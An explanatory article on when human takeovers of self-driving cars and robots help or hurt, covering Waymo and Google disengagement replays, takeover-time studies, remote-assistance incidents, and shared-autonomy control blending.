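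The method can err in both directions because each model gives a single reaction to a given situation, whereas real drivers vary. A distracted driver might hit a car that the modelled driver avoids, and an unusually alert one might avoid a collision that the model predicts. Schwall and colleagues suggest improving the method by assigning probabilities to a range of reactions.

A less obvious weakness is that the engineers use the models only where the paths overlap. Elsewhere, other road users repeat what they did during the original drive, which was partly a response to the test driver. If a cyclist stopped because the test driver sounded the horn, the cyclist also stops in the replay, and the engineers may miss a collision that the horn prevented.

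The developer also runs the test on its own product with private behaviour models, so outsiders cannot repeat it. A 2017 blog post, *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, pointed out that if companies had to hand over their sensor logs, independent parties could compare incidents and perhaps run them in a simulator. Waymo's replays have also produced collisions that its cars would have had, but a company still has an obvious interest in the result when its test driver has just hurt someone.

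### The crash of 19 October 2018

Shortly after seven in the morning on 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, at about 21 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry. According to the *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* that Waymo filed with the state, a box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car in the lane to the minivan's left began to move into the minivan's lane to avoid it. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the lane on the right. A motorcycle behind the minivan, travelling at about 28 mph, had just entered that lane to overtake. It collided with the minivan's right rear corner, and the rider went to hospital with injuries.

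Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* gives the company's account of the crash. The test driver was concentrating on the car and did not see the motorcyclist. The self-driving system was tracking both and, according to Waymo, correctly predicted what each would do. In the company's simulation, the minivan slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

In this case, the self-driving system had information the driver lacked, because the minivan's sensors covered every direction at once while he could look in only one. Taking over was a separate decision from swerving, and the swerve caused the harm. If the driver had taken control and braked, he might have done much the same as the simulated car.

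Waymo's conclusion is plausible, though the company published no speeds or distances from the simulation to support it. Slowing down in front of a faster motorcycle is risky, but this rider had already moved aside to pass. It is also uncertain whether the driver of the merging car would have kept merging. The outcome does not show that the test driver was careless, since he had only a moment to respond to what looked like an imminent collision.

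Waymo ticked "conventional mode", meaning a person was driving, on the collision form. That is accurate, but sorting crashes by driving mode groups this one with crashes in which the self-driving system played no part.

### Google's 13 prevented contacts

A single crash cannot show whether takeovers do more harm than good overall. Google's report to California for September 2014 to November 2015 is better evidence, because the company replayed a whole series of takeovers. *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) gives a total of 341 reportable disengagements over 424,331 miles on public roads. In 272 of them, the software detected a fault and signalled the driver to take over, which drivers did in under a second on average. Only the other 69 were overrides, in which the driver chose to step in for safety reasons.

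In simulation, the car would have touched another object in 13 of the 69 cases. Google attributed ten of these contacts to its own software and three to another driver's recklessness. Two of the contacts involved traffic cones.

The remaining 56 takeovers prevented nothing, but they did no harm either unless they caused contacts of their own. Let p be the chance that an unneeded takeover causes a contact. If all contacts are equally serious, then:

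contacts prevented on balance = 13 − 56p

This is negative only if p is greater than 13/56, or 23%. So four out of five takeovers could be unnecessary and test drivers would still do more good than harm, as long as fewer than about one in four of those unnecessary takeovers ended in a collision. This threshold depends heavily on how many takeovers were needed.

| Needed takeovers, out of 69 | Unneeded takeovers | Risk per unneeded takeover at which harm equals benefit |
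|---|---|---|
| 18 | 51 | 35% |
| 13 (Google's figure) | 56 | 23% |
| 8 | 61 | 13% |
| 1 | 68 | 1.5% |

The rows for 18 and 8 cover the cases where Google's simulator missed five contacts or predicted five that would not have happened. Neither error would change the conclusion much, because it is hard to believe that even one in eight precautionary takeovers causes a collision. Severity could matter more. If the average contact caused by a takeover did four times as much harm as the average one prevented, the break-even would fall from 23% to about 6%. A difference that large is conceivable, since some of the prevented contacts were with traffic cones and a bad swerve can put a motorcyclist in hospital.

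IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 disengagements by the nine companies that tested on public roads in California in 2016, none of which resulted in an accident. If the true risk of an accident were above about 0.12% per disengagement, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing none. Even at a risk of 0.12%, takeovers would prevent more accidents than they cause if more than about one in 860 prevented an accident.

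That estimate probably understates the risk of sudden takeovers, which matter most here. The 2,578 include many cases where the software reported a fault, and a driver who calmly accepts control on a clear road is less likely to hit something than one who swerves away from a merging car. The companies also reported the figures themselves. Still, the gap between 0.12% and 23% is so wide that Google's test drivers very probably did more good than harm.

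Takeovers bring less benefit as the car improves. Five of Google's 13 simulated contacts came from the 370,000 miles driven in 2015, and the other eight from the roughly 54,000 miles before that. The rate fell from about one in 7,000 miles to one in 74,000. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, expected it to keep falling but warned that it might rise again when the cars moved to more complicated surroundings. If drivers keep taking over just as often while fewer takeovers are needed, the break-even risk drops towards the bottom row of the table. In that row, the 2018 crash would cancel out the benefit if it resulted from one of 68 unneeded takeovers.

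### Waymo's record in 2019

Schwall and colleagues repeated the exercise over a much longer distance. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with test drivers in 2019, and another 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The researchers counted every contact, including cases where a pedestrian walked into a stationary car, and found 18 on the road and 29 in simulation, for a total of 47.

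| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag deployed in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In 27 of the 29 simulated cases, the test driver had avoided contact. In the other two, the vehicles still touched after the driver took over, but the simulated impact without the takeover was moderately worse. About 45% of the contacts that test drivers prevented or softened would have carried a real chance of injury, compared with 22% of the actual contacts, many of which were low-speed bumps from behind.

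One night, for instance, a test driver avoided a collision with a car coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane. In the replay without the test driver, the Waymo braked to a full stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too drunk, ill or tired to react, so they kept that car on its recorded path.

In four other cases, another driver tried to pass a Waymo on the right as it slowed and signalled for a right turn. The test driver took over each time, and in all four simulations without the takeover, the Waymo turned into the passing car. These cases are almost the reverse of the 2018 crash, in which the system had detected a motorcycle on the right that the test driver had not noticed. Always favouring either the test driver or the software would therefore have led to collisions that the other would have avoided.

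Simulated contacts occurred about once every 210,000 miles, compared with once every 33,000 miles in Google's earlier report. The roads and counting methods differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress. The figures are also out of date, since they describe software from 2019.

More than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements led to no contact in simulation, which implies that there were at least 27,000 disengagements. Schwall and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety, but do not say how many. Putting the total into the break-even formula therefore cannot show that takeovers were almost always pointless. They also did not work out how many contacts the takeovers caused, because they were measuring how the car would have driven by itself. The paper shows that test drivers prevented some collisions, but without those two numbers it does not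 show whether the average takeover was worth making.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By December 2025 they had driven 170.7 million miles this way, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*. The main cities were Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The company calculates that its cars are involved in 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, although some safety advocates call the data incomplete (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

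This figure compares driverless cars with ordinary motorists, who drive every mile of their journeys. A test driver controls the car only after a takeover, in situations very different from an average mile. Test drivers also differ from average motorists because Waymo chooses people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues therefore warn against using test drivers' performance to predict how other drivers would do. For the same reason, ordinary drivers' crash rates are a poor guide to how test drivers would do.

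The comparison does put a limit on how much test drivers could help. Waymo's figure implies that its driverless cars would have eight crashes with serious injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Perfect supervision could prevent at most those eight, and takeovers that caused more than eight would do net harm however many they prevented. The crash rate doesn't show how many crashes takeovers would actually prevent or cause. A company could find out by running the same cars on the same roads with and without test drivers, but serious crashes are so rare that it would need an enormous number of miles. Schwall and colleagues considered 6.1 million miles too few to draw conclusions about severe collisions even for the car alone.

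Cars that perform well on average can still perform badly on particular roads. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The California DMV uses that term only when a severe injury is substantially likely unless it restricts the cars before an investigation is complete. The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Takeovers at construction zones might therefore prevent crashes.

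### Why disengagement counts mislead

Most of the public data on takeovers comes from the annual disengagement reports that California has required since 2014. The last set covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The number of miles per disengagement can be mistaken for a safety score. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treated it as one when it calculated that the self-driving company Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and concluded that the data was not "a vote of confidence".

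Nuro's software may have got worse, but the number could have fallen for other reasons. According to the 2017 blog post, companies typically tell their safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, and what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies. A company can improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer before disengaging, which might make its testing more dangerous. City streets full of pedestrians are also much harder than motorways, so a company that moves its tests into town will probably report more disengagements with the same software.

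Companies have also interpreted the reporting rules differently. In the 2016 reports, according to the same post, Cruise mostly listed "planned" disengagements, which did not belong there, and left out unplanned ones that did. Companies need not report takeovers on private roads, in other states, under a permit for commercial deployment, or from driver-assistance systems that require constant supervision. CBT News found that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 and has reported none since 2019, so the reports do not show how often Tesla owners take over from their cars' software or whether they are right to. The California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

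California replaced its earlier reporting requirements with new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the new rules as focusing on measures such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Each month, companies must report every case in which a test driver took over because a malfunction prevented the car from driving reliably, including the time, the place and a plain-language description of the cause. This requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect.

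Companies must report these failures even when their own simulations predict no crash. The hard-braking reports should also depend less on how cautious the test driver is, since they cover sharp braking by the car while it is driving itself, with or without a person on board.

In one respect, however, the new data will be less useful for judging overrides. The California DMV confirms that companies no longer have to report when a test driver takes over from a working car as a precaution. The state would still learn of a crash like the one in 2018 from separate collision reports, but it would not know how many similar takeovers ended safely, and no one can estimate the risk of these takeovers without that number.

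## The cost of handing control to a person

Taking over a moving car takes time, and for a while afterwards people often drive worse than if they had been driving all along. A competent driver can therefore do worse than an automated system even in a situation they would have handled better had they already been in control. In the formula for the override loss, H is the result the person gets after taking over, including any harm from the transfer itself. Let S be the result of a driver who was already in control, and T the performance lost in the transfer. Then:

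H = S − T

A takeover improves on the system's result only if a person already in control would outperform the system by more than the performance lost in the transfer. Suppose a car would get safely through 95% of hazards of a certain kind, and a driver already in control would get through 97%. If the transfer lowers the driver's success rate by four percentage points, a driver who takes over gets through 93%, two points fewer than the car by itself.

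### Requested takeovers and takeovers the driver starts

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes Lu's classification of three ways a transfer of control can begin. The driver may choose to take over, may have to, or may be required to by the system. Only a driver who chooses to take over is overriding a system that could have carried on.

This changes what the takeover should be compared with. If a car requests a takeover because it has reached its limits, A is the result of what it does when nobody responds, which is usually to stop. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, an experiment with drivers who had been asleep, the simulated car gives 30 seconds' warning and then stops. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so even a clumsy takeover may be better than none. If the driver takes over from a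 car that is working normally, A is the result of its normal driving, which is much harder to improve on.

The performance lost in the transfer also differs when people decide to take over themselves. They have usually been watching the road, so they have less catching up to do. But they may act hastily on incomplete information, like the test driver in the 2018 Waymo crash, who had not seen the motorcycle.

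Most of the research is about requested takeovers in cars with Level 3 automation, which let the driver read or watch a film but may signal the driver to take over at any time. In Level 2 cars, the driver has to keep watching the road.

### From the warning to steady driving

A driver who has been doing something else must notice the warning, look back at the road, work out what is happening, move their hands and feet to the controls and then steady the car. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe a similar sequence of mental and physical steps in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. The steps overlap, and drivers can finish the physical ones well before they understand the traffic around them.

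Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the steps for 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator without motion. One group drove manually along a motorway. The others rode in an automated car at 120 km/h and either watched it drive, read newspaper articles on a tablet or played Tetris on a tablet. Each person went through five situations in which the car sounded a warning and displayed red hands on a steering wheel. The times below show how long it took for 90% of the Tetris players, the most distracted group, to complete each step.

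| Step | Time after the warning | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| Switching off the automation | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

Many of these drivers therefore controlled the car for several seconds before they checked their speed or what was behind them. Some of that delay would have occurred without the transfer, because people who were already driving also took time to make these glances. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower.

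The distances show how far ahead a car must detect that it will need help. The car was not out of control over those distances. It kept driving safely until the person switched the automation off, and it stopped by itself if the driver did not take over within ten seconds, as some did not. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that drivers need more than eight seconds if at least 90% are to react correctly, so a car at 120 km/h must detect the problem from at least 267 metres away.

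Drivers who had only been watching were much quicker, and about 90% had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds. They were still slower than people who were already driving, even though each automated drive lasted only about five minutes. This is the study's best evidence about drivers who take over by choice, since they too will usually have been watching. It suggests that they lose less time in the transfer but still lose some.

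Steadying the car is the slowest part of taking over from automation. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports results for 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. In both, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 70 mph.

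After the first ten seconds or so, drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off on schedule than with a version that always switched off when they were looking away. Merat and colleagues attribute this to drivers expecting the scheduled change, but distraction may explain part of the difference.

### The average takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, with 520 averages from 129 experiments and 4,556 participants. Each time ran from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres. The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

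Much of that range reflects how urgently people had to react rather than how fast they were able to. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. When people have time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so, and argue that a short takeover time should not always be a design goal.

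They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments to see what made drivers faster or slower:

| Difference between conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter warning time | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 seconds |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
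| Warning, compared with no warning | −0.58 seconds |
| Sound instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figure for sound comes from five or fewer experiments. The handheld-device effect appeared in all three analyses, but its size is less certain. In a model that combined all the experiments, holding a device lengthened a typical takeover from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, less than half the effect in the table. By either estimate, putting down a tablet and moving one's arms back to the wheel takes a large share of the takeover time. Mentally demanding tasks that left the eyes and hands free had no clear effect on takeover time, and neither did the driver's age.

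Experiments can make takeovers look faster than they would be on the road, because participants get practice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for instance, each participant took over nine times at 100 km/h, in three densities of traffic and with three levels of mental task. This design is good for comparing conditions, but in most of the takeovers the driver had just done several others, whereas the owner of a reliable automated car might go months without one.

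Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). At 120 km/h, a car travels between 63 and about 860 metres in that time. Zhang and colleagues add that experimenters exclude participants who never react, so the published averages are too low.

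Takeover times seem to be shorter on real roads than in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four car manufacturers. They treat this as a warning about applying simulator results to real cars. The times were probably also shorter because the manufacturers' drivers were mostly trained test drivers watching the road, while people in simulators were often busy with something else.

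### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and then swerve into someone. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues measured the speed and quality of takeovers in a moving simulator at BMW. Participants travelled at 120 km/h in an automated car while doing a visual search task. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a crash blocking their lane, and their car sounded a warning either five or seven seconds before they would have hit it. A comparison group met the same crash while driving manually, without a warning.

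| | Five seconds: after a takeover | Five seconds: already driving | Seven seconds: after a takeover | Seven seconds: already driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Average acceleration in the manoeuvre | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

High acceleration means hard braking or sharp steering, which brings a car closer to losing its grip on the road. The people who took over produced two to three times as much acceleration as those who were already driving. Even with seven seconds' warning, they manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers who had only five, although they had more time left after first reacting. Since all the participants were ordinary licensed drivers facing the same hazard, the difference measures T fairly directly, though in acceleration rather than crashes.

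Drivers given five seconds' warning first braked after an average of 2.1 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for those given seven. But they also braked more often, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This did no harm because the experimenters had left the next lane empty, but on a real road there might have been a motorcycle in it. The comparison groups were very small, and the difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups could be due to chance.

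Kuehn and colleagues found a smaller effect on driving. Some drivers had collisions or near-collisions after taking over, but to a similar extent as those driving manually. They did not brake later for a hazard or follow other vehicles more closely, and the most distracted drove a little more slowly, apparently out of caution.

Differences between the two experiments may explain this. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, the manual drivers also got a warning, and the automated car could brake hard for an obstacle until the person switched it off. In the BMW study, the driver had to deal with a sudden obstacle within seconds. The performance lost in a transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the car can keep the situation under control while the person catches up.

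The loss in performance also varies between people in ways a driving test would not reveal. In *Highly automated driving*, an experiment on collisions during takeovers, working memory was the main predictor of success, followed by hand-eye coordination and then driving experience. Someone taking over has seconds to build a picture of the traffic, while someone already driving can build it gradually.

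### How much warning is enough

According to Liang and colleagues, researchers have recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' warning before they must take over from an automated car. In the studies they compared, the takeover time, measured to the driver's first deliberate action, averaged about 2.65 seconds. They subtracted each study's average takeover time from the warning it recommended and found that drivers needed about six more seconds after that first action. A car that allowed only for the takeover time would give its driver less than a third of the warning these studies recommend.

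Liang and colleagues propose that results follow an inverted U, improving as the warning gets longer and then slowly getting worse. A driver who sees no hazard may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. They based the curve on the pattern of earlier findings and did not measure it, and the results it describes include comfort and efficiency as well as safety. Much of the decline with long warnings is in comfort and efficiency, so the curve is weak evidence that long warnings cause crashes.

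One proposal is for the car to predict how long the driver will need to take over, for example from the driver's gaze and the traffic, and to add a margin. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would then get more notice than one watching an empty road. This works only if the car can predict early enough that it will need help.

Some current cars give very little warning before a driver must take over. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifted out of their lanes after reaching their systems' limits. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both figures are shorter than the fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues compiled. A driver who was watching might have noticed the drift earlier, but one who waited for the warning would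 almost certainly have reacted too late.

### The school bus in Austin

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff to help when a car gets stuck or its software has low confidence in what to do next. They face a similar problem because they join a situation partway through and see it only through the car's cameras.

On 12 January 2026 at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo stopped first. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus, and the Waymo asked its remote staff,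 "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Another car followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had asked for help, so the agent did not step in to overrule it. But the car was already stopped legally when it asked, and the agent's answer led it to drive on illegally. If the car would otherwise have waited for the bus to leave, it would not have committed the offence without the advice.

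It is uncertain whether the car would have waited, because Waymo's cars had also been passing stopped school buses for other reasons. By the time the company recalled its cars in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Waymo said that a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on.

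In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began examining whether the update had adequately fixed the problem in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A remote agent who gives the right answer can therefore prevent the same kind of offence that the agent in Michigan caused.

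To find out which happens more often, we would need to know how many questions the agents answer and how many of those answers are wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters to seven self-driving companies in 2026, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

### Tesla's three crashes under remote control

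Waymo's agents advise the car, while Tesla also lets remote staff drive it, at up to 10 mph. Tesla has reported three crashes in which they were doing so, which Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes:

| Date and city | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
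| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

In each case, the system was stuck or someone had asked for help. Because the remote drivers were dealing with situations in which the system had already run into trouble, these crashes are not evidence that they made worse decisions than the software would have.

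Tesla's crash reports do not give a failure rate either, because they leave out remote interventions that ended without a crash. Electrek notes that every intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but that would be true however safe remote driving was. Three crashes in 30 interventions would be a rate of 10%, and three in 3,000 would be 0.1%. Tesla has not published the number of interventions, so no one outside the company can say which is closer.

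The alternative to remote driving was probably to leave the car where it was until someone arrived, which would have annoyed people and perhaps blocked the road. In the two Austin crashes, a safety monitor was already in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Someone in the car can see the kerb directly and feel the car climb it, so the monitor might have done better than a remote colleague relying on a screen.

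### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

Remote driving delays both the driver's view of the road and the commands sent back to the car. Senator Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of the companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of 100 to 250 milliseconds. At Motional, images took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker and replies took 80 milliseconds to get back. In those 380 milliseconds, a car moves 1.7 metres at 10 mph and nearly 12 metres at 70 mph, not counting the person's reaction time.

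Tesla did not say how long its delay was. Even with a delay of 300 milliseconds, the vehicle controlled by the driver in Houston would have travelled less than 30 centimetres at 2 mph before the driver could respond, so a limited view is a better explanation for hitting a hidden stump. At 8 or 9 mph, a vehicle would have travelled more than a metre during the same delay, which could matter next to a fence or a barricade.

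Delay matters much less for advice, because the car does its own steering and braking while it waits. Delay probably does not explain the Austin mistake, since the Waymo was standing still and the stop arms were out throughout. Waymo's average delay within the US is 150 milliseconds. Half of the company's remote staff are in the Philippines and do not need a US driving licence. Markey's office criticises this, but the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

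The other advantage of advice is that the car can reject it. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. This safeguard helps when the car has good evidence of its own, as when its sensors can detect a wall blocking the path an agent suggests. It is weakest when the car needs a person's help. If the software can't reliably determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting an agent's answer.

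A car could compensate by treating the two mistakes differently. If the agent wrongly says the signals are on, the car waits behind a bus for no reason, but if the agent wrongly says they are off, the car may drive towards children crossing the road. The car could therefore wait after a single "yes" but require a second opinion before acting on a "no". This rule would be much harder to apply to remote driving, where a person makes a continuous stream of small decisions.

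As a compromise, Waymo lets specially trained staff in the US move a car that is stuck in traffic forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. The low speed and fixed steering limit the damage a late or mistaken command can do, although they would not have helped anyone see a stump in the grass. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that its staff had never used the function outside training.

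## Combining a person's commands with a robot's own plan

Tesla's remote drivers replace everything the self-driving system would have done. Shared autonomy is a partial override, in which software combines a person's commands and the robot's own plan into one action, usually many times a second. Someone might use a joystick to move a robot arm roughly towards a cup while the software corrects the angle of the hand. Engineers have built wheelchairs, drones and remote-controlled arms this way, because people often know what they want a robot to do but find the robot hard to steer.

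### How two safe commands can cause a collision

The simplest way to combine two commands is to take a weighted average:

action = (1 − a) × person's command + a × robot's action

Here a is the robot's share of control. When a is 0, the person steers alone, and when a is 1, the robot ignores the person. By the time Trautman published *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), this linear blend had become the usual method, especially for powered wheelchairs.

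The formula averages the commands, but the result is not necessarily the average of what each command would produce alone. Suppose a robot is moving forward at one metre per second towards a post two metres ahead. The post is one metre wide and the robot is 60 cm wide, so the robot's centre must pass more than 80 cm to one side of the post's centre. The person steers left at 0.5 metres per second, while the robot plans to steer right at the same speed.

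| Robot's share, a | Sideways speed | Position on reaching the post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m/s left | 1 m left | Passes with 20 cm to spare |
| 0.25 | 0.25 m/s left | 0.5 m left | Collision |
| 0.5 | 0 | Dead centre | Collision |
| 0.75 | 0.25 m/s right | 0.5 m right | Collision |
| 1 | 0.5 m/s right | 1 m right | Passes with 20 cm to spare |

Any share from 0.1 to 0.9 causes a collision. The person's commands and the robot's plan would each have succeeded alone, so the whole loss comes from combining them.

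Trautman proved that a linear blend is generally not the best choice when either the person or the robot has more than one good option, such as two ways around a post. His alternative keeps all of the robot's safe routes and scores each one:

score = robot's rating of the route × agreement with the person's path

Agreement falls quickly with the distance d between the two paths, as exp(−d²/2γ), where γ sets how closely the robot must follow the person. Suppose the robot rates the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and γ is 1. The left-hand route matches the person's path, so its agreement is 1 and its score is 0.4. The right-hand route is two metres away, so its agreement is about 0.14 and its score is about 0.08. The robot therefore goes left with the person, even though it rated the right-hand route slightly higher. Trautman ran no experiments, so this result describes only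 an idealised model.

Some commands cannot be averaged. On a grid, for example, no single move lies between "up" and "right", as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out. In such cases, designers can switch control between the person and the robot, as in a takeover.

### Helping more as the goal becomes clearer

A fixed share of control does not reflect how much the robot has worked out about the person's intentions. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proposed that the share should depend on the robot's confidence in its guess at the goal. Their companion paper, *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), explains that the robot guesses by comparing the path the person has steered so far with the most efficient path to each object. It rates an object as an unlikely goal if the person has gone far out of the way. The robot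 then plans a movement to the likeliest object and blends that plan with the person's commands.

They tested this with eight students and HERB, a robot with arms, as they report in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*. The students moved HERB's arm by moving their own in front of a tracking system, and had to grasp the farther of two objects. The robot's confidence depended on its distance d from the object it was aiming for:

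confidence = 1 − d/D, or zero if d is greater than D

If the cut-off D is 50 cm, for instance, confidence is 0.8 at a distance of 10 cm. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share of control, a, rose with confidence up to a maximum, so the student always kept some control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a minimum. The researchers also made the robot aim for the wrong object in half of the tasks.

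| Task | Robot aims for the right object | Robot aims for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Similar times, opinions split | Timid help faster and preferred |
| Hard | Aggressive help faster for every student, and all preferred it | Timid help faster and preferred |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and they took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help. This difference depends on how often the robot was wrong, which the researchers set at half the time. Aggressive help therefore lost about 39 seconds more when the robot had the wrong goal than it saved when the robot had the right one. If it saved 10 seconds with the right goal, for example, it lost about 49 with the wrong one, and the robot would have to identify the goal correctly more than 83% of the time for aggressive help to save time overall.

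Students mostly preferred the faster mode, but some liked timid help on easy tasks even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot make a mistake, students distrusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's movements whether it was right. Dragan and Srinivasa think task difficulty explains why people liked strong help in one earlier study but preferred to steer by themselves in another.

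### Planning for several goals at once

A robot that waits until it is sure of the goal gives little help at the start, and on a cluttered table it may never be sure. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, designed a robot that helps while the goal is still uncertain. It keeps a probability for each object and updates it as the person moves the joysticks. For each movement it could make, it then calculates:

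expected cost = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × remaining cost if that is the goal)

The robot makes the movement with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the cost is time, and one cup stands ahead to the left and another ahead to the right. If the robot moves straight forward, it will need ten more seconds to reach either cup. If it moves left, it will need nine for the left cup and 13 for the right. When the person is equally likely to want either cup, moving left takes 11 seconds on average, so the robot goes forward, which helps with both. It turns left only when the probability that the person wants the left cup exceeds 75%.

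The full problem is too hard to solve exactly, because the robot would have to consider everything it might learn later. Javdani and colleagues simplified it by assuming that the robot will learn the true goal right after its next movement, and they added a penalty for departing from the person's command. The robot updates its probabilities from the person's inputs alone, because counting its own movements as evidence would create a feedback loop. For example, a robot drifting towards a block would become ever more confident that the person wanted that block.

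Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with this system and once with a blend based on Dragan and Srinivasa's. They were significantly faster with the new system and moved the joysticks less. Yet they tended to prefer the blend, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blend) to 7 (new system), although with so few people this could be due to chance. They noticed they were faster with the new system but felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

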